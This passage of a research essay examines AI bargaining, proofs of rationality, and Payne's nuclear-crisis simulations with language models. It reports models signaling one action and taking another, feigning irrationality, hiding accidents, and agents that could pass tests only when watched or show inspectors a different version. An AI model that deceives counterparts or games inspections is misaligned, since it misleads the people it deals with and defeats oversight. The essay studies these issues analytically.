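DiGiovanni and Clifton then give B a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from a wrong guess, so without further information it doesn't try. Inspectors who came to assess B's army would also discover the weak point. If an attack on it would cost B $5, a strong B that admitted the inspectors would end up with $60, so it prefers to keep them out and fight for $65.

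The proposed solution is for B to disclose everything only if A has already bound itself not to exploit B's weak point and to divide the money according to each side's true odds of winning a war. A strong B then gets $75 and A gets $25, each $10 more than it would get from war.

In the general model, each player submits a device that reads the other devices, then chooses an action and decides which players may see its owner's private information. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, a device reveals this information to players with matching devices and plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and withhold their private information, because a player who knew it might escape the punishment. With such devices, the players can reach any outcome that gives each of them at least what it would expect under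 punishment. These outcomes always include efficient ones, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without hurting another.

An agent doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can show its strength without revealing a weak point. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a longer version of the paper, points out that AI agents may be unable to do this. An agent that shares its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network without clearly separate parts, may expose information that others can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, suggest putting an agent's goals and commitments in separate modules, or having AIs check each other's code in a secure simulator that prevents unauthorized leaks. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), however, notes that revealing source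 code may be impractical and that commitments built in different ways may be incompatible.

In the war example, the private information is about armies, and every type of B chooses what is best for it. The theorem can be applied to a crazy type only by describing it as a player with unusual payoffs, as Weinstein and Yildiz do. But if that player prefers fighting to every available settlement, fighting it counts as efficient, and the theorem no longer guarantees peace.

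### What a proof would have to cover

When A attacks, B needs to know whether A would stop at an armistice. To judge this, B has to know A's aims as well as whether A reasons well, because an A that prefers total war to an armistice may calculate perfectly and still behave like the crazy type. B also has to know whether A has made an earlier commitment that its present aims can't override, perhaps to a third party B has never met.

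B would also need to know that the agent it inspects is the one that will act. This is hardly a problem in Tennenholtz's model, because the shared computer runs the programs the players submitted, although he still has to assume that the players carry out the actions their programs select. A rival's AI would run on the rival's own machines, so its owner could show one version and use another, or retrain the agent after the inspection. B would need continuing access to the hardware, or some other way to link the inspected code to what the agent later does.

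B might ask A for its reasoning instead of its code. A language model can write out the steps that lead to a decision, which are far easier to read than billions of parameters. But A writes this text itself and may benefit if B believes it. Before relying on it, B would have to confirm that the written steps determine what A does, for example by altering them and seeing whether the decision changes.

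Behavioral tests avoid the problem of interpretation, since one agent can watch what the other does in a staged dispute. An agent that always attacked would fail the first test, but one that goes to war only in rare circumstances is much harder to detect. If it would attack in one crisis in a thousand, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 staged crises without attacking, and a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000. These figures hold only if the staged crises resemble the real one and the agent can't tell them apart. If it can, a clean record may only show that it behaves well when it is being tested.

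Who runs the tests also matters. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and report only some of the results. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments are possible, and selective reporting could benefit the sender, the sender can't persuade as well as it could by binding itself to the single best experiment. Suppose rational agents always pass a test and crazy ones pass one time in five. A single pass reduces the probability that A is crazy from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. But if A could have taken the test ten times in private, a crazy A would have an 89 percent chance of passing at least once, so a reported pass reduces the probability only to 0.9 percent. An honest A faces the same suspicion unless it can prove that it ran no other tests.

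### Why a rational agent might withhold the proof

Even if all these difficulties disappeared and any rational agent could get a free and perfect certificate of its rationality, A would have little use for one in the attack game. When B's payoff from an armistice, w, is 1.1, a certified A knows that B would retaliate, so it keeps the peace and gets 2. If every rational A showed a certificate, B would conclude that any A that didn't show one was crazy, and would surrender if it attacked. A rational A could then get 3 by hiding its certificate and attacking.

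In equilibrium, some rational countries therefore withhold their certificates. Of the 990 rational countries in the earlier calculation, the 890 or so that keep the peace lose nothing by showing theirs. The other 100 withhold theirs and still attack. B retaliates as often as before and still expects 2.78, so a certificate that A may withhold doesn't change the outcome.

Unraveling fails here because a rational A gains when B mistakes it for a crazy attacker, whereas a strong army gains by being recognized as strong. B can't profitably pay for proof either, since persuading every rational A to show its certificate would mean paying each of them 1, leaving B with only 1.99 on average.

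*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broad class of games in which the party with the evidence doesn't gain from being fully known. In some equilibria, being able to prove something leaves that party worse off than having no evidence at all.

Two remedies work better for B. One is an inspection that A can't refuse. B then learns whether A is rational, the 99 percent of countries that are rational keep the peace, and B surrenders to the 1 percent that are crazy. The other is for B to commit itself, visibly and in advance, to retaliate against every attack. A rational A then gets only 1.9 from attacking and prefers peace, while a crazy A attacks anyway, which leads to total war. The table gives the results calculated from the model for both remedies and for a third arrangement, in which A commits itself first.

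| Arrangement | Rational A gets | B expects | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2 | 2.78 | 10% |
| Certificate that A may withhold | 2 | 2.78 | 10% |
| Inspection that A cannot refuse | 2 | 2.98 | 0% |
| B visibly bound to retaliate | 2 | 2.97 | 1% |
| A visibly bound to attack and to answer retaliation with total war | 3 | 1 | 0% |

Inspection gives B a slightly higher expected payoff than its commitment does, but only if inspectors make almost no mistakes. Suppose both sides see the result. If inspectors pass one crazy A in 20 as rational, B's expected payoff falls to 2.97, the same as with the commitment. Labeling a rational A as crazy is worse for B, because B will surrender and A can attack freely. An error rate of half a percent cancels the advantage of inspection, and at 10 percent B's expected payoff is back to 2.78. A rational A might also act crazy in the tests, since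 it gets 3 if it fails and 2 if it passes. If every rational A could do this convincingly, B would learn nothing from the tests.

B can commit to fighting without knowing anything about A, as long as A sees the commitment and believes it. But once a crazy A has attacked, B would rather surrender, so the commitment has to bind B even when fighting hurts it. The commitment prevents most attacks, but it also makes B look to an outsider like a crazy type that fights however much it loses.

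A can use the same technology. If A uses it first (last row of the table), B surrenders every time, so there is no war, but B gets only 1. If both sides bind themselves without seeing the other's commitment, every dispute ends in total war and both get 0. Being able to make believable commitments helps B only if B commits first or the two can coordinate.

Proof of rationality is more useful when conflict comes from fear. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a side that offered no proof would look like a probable attacker and invite a first strike. Both sides therefore have a reason to prove that they are rational and peaceful. The value of the proof depends on whether a rational agent wants to reassure or intimidate its counterpart, and in a real dispute it may want to do both.

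### Rational agents that act crazy

Inspection might also reveal that a rational agent really is committed to acting aggressively. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, explores how this could happen in a game of chicken. Alice faces an opponent who can predict exactly what she will do. He chooses first whether to dare or swerve, and she chooses after seeing his move. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she would dare whatever he did, and dares if he predicts that she would swerve if he dared. A crazy opponent always dares.

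If Alice plans to dare regardless, she gets 0 against a normal opponent and loses 10 in a crash with a crazy one. If she plans to swerve whenever her opponent dares, both kinds dare and she loses 1 either way. Swerving is therefore better when the chance that her opponent is crazy is above one in ten. A normal opponent then exploits her caution by daring, just as the rational attacker exploits B's.

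Macé and colleagues focus mainly on the case where Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans to dare, sees her opponent dare, and only then realizes that he might be crazy. They argue that she should ask what probability she ought to have given this possibility at the start, and then follow the plan that would have been best. If the probability is above one in ten, she should swerve. But a normal opponent who foresees this can dare in order to make her think of it. Macé and colleagues accept that Alice can be exploited this way, because if she ignored the possibility, she would also ignore opponents who really were going to crash into her.

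In the online discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that allowing for an irrational opponent changes the game hugely. A co-author replied that crazy agents "need not be irrational". They might have unusual preferences that make daring the best choice whatever Alice does. In a more complex negotiation, they might have rationally committed to a principle of fairness that the other side had not thought of. The reader later said that "crazy" could just as well mean a normal opponent who had committed first.

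Intelligence on both sides doesn't remove the doubt, mainly because each agent may be certain that the other calculates correctly and still not know what it wants or what it has already promised. Clifton describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. It behaves like Myerson's insistent bargainer, although it maximizes its own expected payoff and never chose to commit itself. Clifton thinks agents that lose nothing from conflict are unlikely, but milder versions of such preferences also leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

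AI systems could acquire spiteful preferences in training. If developers select the agents that do best relative to others, an agent can succeed by sacrificing some of its own score to reduce a rival's. An AI that learns from human behavior might also mistake a human error for a preference. For example, people often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, and a system trained on their choices could mistake the resulting behavior for spite. Clifton offers both as possibilities, by analogy with evolution and psychology, and gives no evidence that any system has developed this way.

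A second commenter feared that agents would deliberately act crazy in ways their opponents had never considered, so that the opponents would take new threats seriously. Others would do the same, and all of them would race to commit before thinking things through. The author replied that this was no worse than if Alice had known about crazy opponents all along, since normal opponents would have exploited her caution then too. That is correct for a game with only one kind of crazy opponent, but it is less reassuring if an agent can keep inventing new kinds.

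### When openness would prevent conflict

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept much of the optimists' case. In Clifton's account, an efficient equilibrium always exists if agents can make conditional commitments, hold binding lotteries over things they can't divide, and disclose private information conditionally. Two AGIs with these abilities would have a peaceful solution available in any dispute where conflict made both worse off.

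They might still fail to choose it. Each may commit to accepting only certain settlements before it knows what the other has committed to, and the two sets may not overlap. Better disclosure doesn't solve this if the commitments come first. Clifton also mentions the possibility that an agent refuses to cooperate with anyone because it suspects that its counterpart punishes conditional cooperators and spares those who always defect. He considers this implausible, but rationality alone doesn't rule it out.

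Clifton suggests that early AGIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings. An agent that could make itself more transparent might not do so if the time it took would let a rival pull ahead. Some systems may also be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to simulate them, which would take a lot of computation.

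Partial progress could even do harm, because agents may make and carry out more threats if commitments become more believable. Clifton reports that unpublished modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he worked, supports this concern. The attack game also supports it to the extent that B loses most when A's commitment is the believable one.

Torges adds in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that more intelligence doesn't make agents start from the same beliefs. Several priors about an opponent may be reasonable, and an AI's prior could depend on accidents of its training, such as which other agents it met. One side may then think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. In the attack game, a mistake about the other side's prior can turn nearly every dispute into a war.

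Agents may also disagree about what counts as a fair offer. Torges cites experiments in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across 15 small-scale societies. Separately trained AIs might differ similarly, though human cultures are only a loose analogy for training runs.

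Optimists can reply that sensible agents would foresee these dangers. They could make their commitments conditional, so that if two demands proved incompatible, both sides would move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that failed. Torges also considers the possibility that advanced agents would reason together about what makes a good bargaining rule and settle on one that both found acceptable. On this view, they would only need to show that they had not yet committed themselves and were willing to adopt a common procedure, rather than prove that they were rational in every respect.

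This reply is strong for agents that meet before either has committed itself, especially if the same developer built both, but weaker for agents that rivals have developed in secret. Torges points out that the agents would also have to bargain over which procedure to use, because each procedure favors one side, and that training is not guaranteed to produce agents inclined to reason in this way. He thinks human developers may be better placed to agree on compatible systems in advance, since they know less about which side each arrangement would favor and so have less reason to hold out for a better one.

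## How AI models treat opponents who seem irrational

Mutual inspection is still only a proposal, so language models set against each other in simulated disputes have to judge their opponents without it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers and recorded what each wrote about its opponent.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

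On every turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced the action it intended to take (its signal) and chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see, such as 80 for a major conventional assault, 450 for a first battlefield nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He counted an action as matching its signal if their values were within 50 points of each other.

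| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings of its signals as not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
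| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Turns that treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

### Unpredictability as a tool

During a game against Claude, Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Elsewhere it claimed to know when it was performing and when it was making a cold-blooded move. Payne compares this to Nixon's madman theory. If Gemini's account is accurate, it was a rational player pretending to be irrational. Payne leaves that open, since a model's description of its own reasoning may not match what determined its move.

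Gemini behaved erratically. It went further than it had signaled 24 percent of the time and fell short 26 percent of the time, so an opponent could learn little from its signals. But on average it escalated no further than Claude did.

This doesn't seem to have helped Gemini, which won the fewest games, four of 12. But 12 games are too few to prove that it hurt, since a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer about 19 percent of the time. Gemini won three of its six games against GPT-5.2, so its whole deficit came from losing five of six to Claude. Nobody ran the most important comparison, in which Gemini plays the same games while keeping its word.

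Seeming irrational also had little to offer, because the models rarely backed down. None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a move at the nuclear level, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In Acharya and Grillo's short game, an attacker gains from seeming crazy because the other side may surrender, but against opponents that never surrender, it can gain at most a milder response.

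### Mistakes about an opponent's rationality

In one game without a deadline in Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 wrote that this "indicates poor self-calibration", and that Claude either failed to foresee how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude did this on purpose. When Claude took an action worth less than 200, it matched its signal 84 percent of the time. When it took one worth between 200 and 500, it went further than its signal 70 percent of the time. Part of this difference arises because the turns are sorted by the action taken, and a severe action has more room to exceed its signal than a mild one. But Claude sometimes explained the tactic. In a passage Payne quotes, it wrote that its rivals probably expected restraint and that a dramatic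 escalation would exploit their mistake.

GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively. In the models of reputation, a player tries to seem irrational, whereas Claude was trying to surprise its opponent and looked incompetent as a side effect. GPT-5.2's view of Claude was also inconsistent. At another point it described Claude as jumping steps "when it suits them", which describes a calculating opponent. The simulation also prompted such assessments by asking every model, on every turn, how well its opponent understood its own abilities.

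It is hard to tell whether the misjudgment affected the result. A side that thinks its opponent has lost control might back down or strike first. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained, but it did so in all its games without a deadline. In the one against its own copy, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Gemini made the opposite mistake and relied too much on an opponent's good sense. On the last turn of a deadline game, it reasoned that all-out nuclear war would be "economic suicide" for GPT-5.2's country, so the warnings had to be a bluff, and it forecast an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

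### Accidents that looked like madness

Payne built such accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose nuclear signaling or anything more severe, its move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than it chose. Only the model that made the move was told that this was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

Some models treated seeming unpredictable as an advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had a "'madman' window" because the other side might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, planned to use the same impression to hold on to territory. Claude once raised the opposite concern, that an accident had shown how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

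The simulation prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did. Opponents blamed the other side's character rather than an accident. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". An opponent might not have believed an admission, but staying silent removed any chance that it would. Payne suggests that the models may have thought ambiguity served them, or that disclosure may not have been in their repertoire. He doesn't report whether opponents gave way more often after an accident, which the madman theory would predict.

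### What came from the script

Much of Gemini's talk of madness came from its briefing. The written profile for the leader of State Beta, one of the two countries, described him as unpredictable but ultimately calculating, with a style that was "intuitive with bravado." When Gemini wrote that it projected an image of "unpredictable bravado" while calculating underneath, it was following this profile closely. Claude did the same when it played Beta, and Payne's discussion attributes one remark to Gemini that his own footnote attributes to Claude.

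Whoever played State Alpha also read the script's description of Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 used the same two words in its assessment of Gemini. Some of the distrust of Gemini may therefore have come from Payne's description of the leader rather than from anything Gemini did.

Payne replies that each model played both leaders in several games and that its style persisted whichever side it was on. He does not publish figures by model and role, so readers cannot check how far this is true, but some of his other evidence supports him. GPT-5.2 also played Beta and never treated unpredictability as a strategy, so the briefing alone does not produce the madman talk. The remarks about exploiting accidents are stronger evidence, because they came from models playing Alpha, whose leader the briefing describes as cautious and deliberative.

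The styles also resemble those in an earlier experiment by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which older models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, and Payne later called it "ruthless, rather than unhinged". OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Claude was flexible.

### What the score rewarded

The scoring is a bigger problem for learning about the causes of war. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. (Threats against cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon.) A side with a large enough lead won outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but didn't reduce the territory there was to win, and Payne describes the contest as zero-sum.

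The simulation therefore offers no deal that would leave both sides better off than fighting, whereas in Fearon's account war is puzzling because such a deal exists. The score rewarded escalation, and the simulation was designed so that restrained models lost ground. This explains at least part of GPT-5.2's poor record in the games without a deadline.

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. The choice looks less irrational given the briefing for that scenario, which told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a rational side that believed this would also strike.

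The number of games is also small, as Payne acknowledges. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is among the firmer results. The model lost six games, including all four that had no deadline. If deadlines had made no difference, its six defeats would have included all four of those games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadlines came with different stories, such as a plot to overthrow the government, and the stories may have mattered as much as the deadlines. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough, which holds whether the deadlines or the stories made the difference.

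In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Leo Keay objects that scenarios this abstract reveal little about real escalation. He simulates specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. He gives the model military doctrine and historical cases and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use in his simulations usually stays limited, and the most common outcomes are stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. He gives no figures in the article, and a model that must consider restraint will probably show more of it. Still, the contrast with the abstract scenarios suggests that how far models escalate depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the crisis.

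Newer versions have since replaced the models Payne studied, as he expected, so his percentages are a poor guide to current systems. He does establish that models of this kind can describe feigned irrationality, sometimes plan to exploit it without a script, and misjudge how deliberate an opponent is. His design cannot test whether any of this makes a fight more likely.

### What models expect of people and of each other

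A cleaner way to study beliefs about rationality is to change only what a model is told about its opponents. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) does this with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22. Each further step of this reasoning lowers the best guess by a third, so players whose rationality is common knowledge all guess 0.

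Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each played 50 times against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you", for 4,200 trials in all. No actual opponents took part. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower when told their opponents were AIs.

| Median guess | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs like itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
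| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Payne's tournament used Claude Sonnet 4 and later relatives of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 when Kim ran the tests in October 2025.

Kim reads the results as a sign of self-awareness and as a ranking in which models place themselves above other AIs and other AIs above people. The ranking of other AIs above people is well supported, with an average gap of about 16 points. The evidence that models place themselves above other AIs is weaker. Among the 21 models, the average gap between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is only about 1 point, and most of the models have the same median guess for both. The claim of self-awareness goes well beyond the data, since a model could produce these guesses by repeating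 what people have written about how computers play.

The models may also overestimate each other's rationality. Twelve of them had a median guess of 0 against other AIs, which is right only if nearly everyone else guesses 0 too. But the average guess across all 28 models was about 8.6. If they had all played each other, the winning guess would have been about 6, and Claude Sonnet 4's usual 9 would have beaten GPT-5's usual 0. A country that overestimated its rival's rationality in the same way would be unprepared if the rival acted irrationally.

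*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) suggests that people share some of this confidence. In the study, people played guessing games against either other people or language models.

Kim's experiment shows that a few words can change how rational a model expects its opponents to be. But in the guessing game, nobody can attack or make a threat, and a player gains nothing by being thought irrational, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would act on that expectation in a dispute.

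### Anger on instruction

Showing anger is a familiar way to seem irrational. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had models haggle over 350 real products after assigning the buyer and the seller an emotion each, or none. Both sides of each negotiation were copies of the same model. The five models were older ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

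Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.4 percent of negotiations, compared with 15 percent for neutral buyers and 29 percent for happy ones. These rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was set below the seller's cost in half the negotiations, to test whether the models would recognize that no deal was possible. In the other half, the rates would be roughly twice as high, which still leaves angry buyers below 1 percent.

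Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but the angry buyers walked away anyway. The faster cuts may reflect shorter talks rather than the anger itself. Talks with angry buyers lasted only about 6 rounds on average, compared with nearly 11 for neutral buyers, and if sellers make their biggest cuts early, a shorter negotiation shows a faster average. Angry sellers also cut their own prices about twice as fast as neutral sellers, which is odd if anger makes a bargainer tougher.

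The prompt told these buyers to display an emotion throughout, and they acted on that emotion when deciding whether to accept an offer. That makes them closer to a crazy type than to a rational player imitating one, who might shout at the seller but would still accept a good offer.

*EmoDistill* (2026) treats emotion as something an agent can select and use when negotiating over debt. It points out that selecting anger doesn't guarantee a believable refusal or a sensible counteroffer, and may instead produce an unjustified ultimatum. Schelling had a similar doubt about human negotiators who feign obstinacy. A model that pretended to be desperate would face the same difficulty, since it would have to show, as well as say, that it could not accept a worse price.

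### A test that would isolate the doubt

None of these experiments isolates doubt about rationality as the cause of a fight between AI agents. Payne's experiment involved mutual doubt between models, but he did not vary that doubt on its own. Kim did vary it, but in a game with nothing to fight over. Luca and colleagues changed how the buyer behaved, so the seller was responding to different behavior as well as to a different impression of the buyer.

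The accidents in Payne's study come closest to a test of how models respond to an opponent who seems reckless, because they happened at random and made a model look more reckless than it was. One could compare the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move after the same choice was carried out as intended. But an accident also wins territory and destroys forces, so the opponent may be reacting to those losses as well as to the apparent recklessness.

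Acharya and Grillo's short game would allow a cleaner comparison, since both sides prefer peace to any war. One copy of a model would play A, the possible attacker, and another would play B. Both would see the payoffs, with B's payoff from an armistice again set at 1.1. The experimenter would change only what the copies are told about who might be playing A.

| What the players hear | Wars predicted when a rational model plays A |
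|---|---|
| A is always a model that is free to choose | None |
| In 1 game in 100, a program that always attacks and never accepts an armistice plays A, and both sides know this | 9 in 100 |
| The same, but only B hears of it, and B knows that A has not | None |
| In 1 game in 100, a program that always keeps the peace plays A, and both sides know this | None |

The predictions follow from the game's equilibrium. Wars against the aggressive program would not count, because the question is whether two rational agents fight each other. In the third condition, A does not know that an attack might frighten B, so it has no reason to mimic the program. If wars appeared in the second condition but not in the third, the reputation motive would be the likely cause. The fourth condition tests whether merely mentioning an irrational player makes models more aggressive.

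Varying the doubt would make the test harder to pass by luck. At 5 percent doubt, the theory predicts war in about 48 of every 100 games between rational models. At 20 percent, it predicts none, because B always surrenders. A model that simply became more nervous or hostile as the doubt grew would not produce this rise and fall.

The experimenter would first have to check that the models play as backward induction predicts when there is no doubt about the opponent's rationality. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's simulation suggests that some models may avoid escalating whatever the payoffs are. If so, the stated payoffs would not describe those models' goals.

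The test would also need more games than Payne ran. Even if models went to war by mistake in only 2 percent of games when they had no doubt about their opponent's rationality, it would take about 160 games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 9 percent. Telling a model that its opponent is a human, another AI or a copy of itself would be easier, but it would have the same problem as the experiments with chess players and students. A model might expect a copy of itself to be friendlier as well as more rational, and the experimenter could not tell which expectation had prevented war.

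The short game can only test mimicking, because B can never attack first. To find out whether fear alone leads to war, the experimenter would have to repeat the conditions in a game like Schelling's, where either side can strike first and neither gains from seeming crazy.
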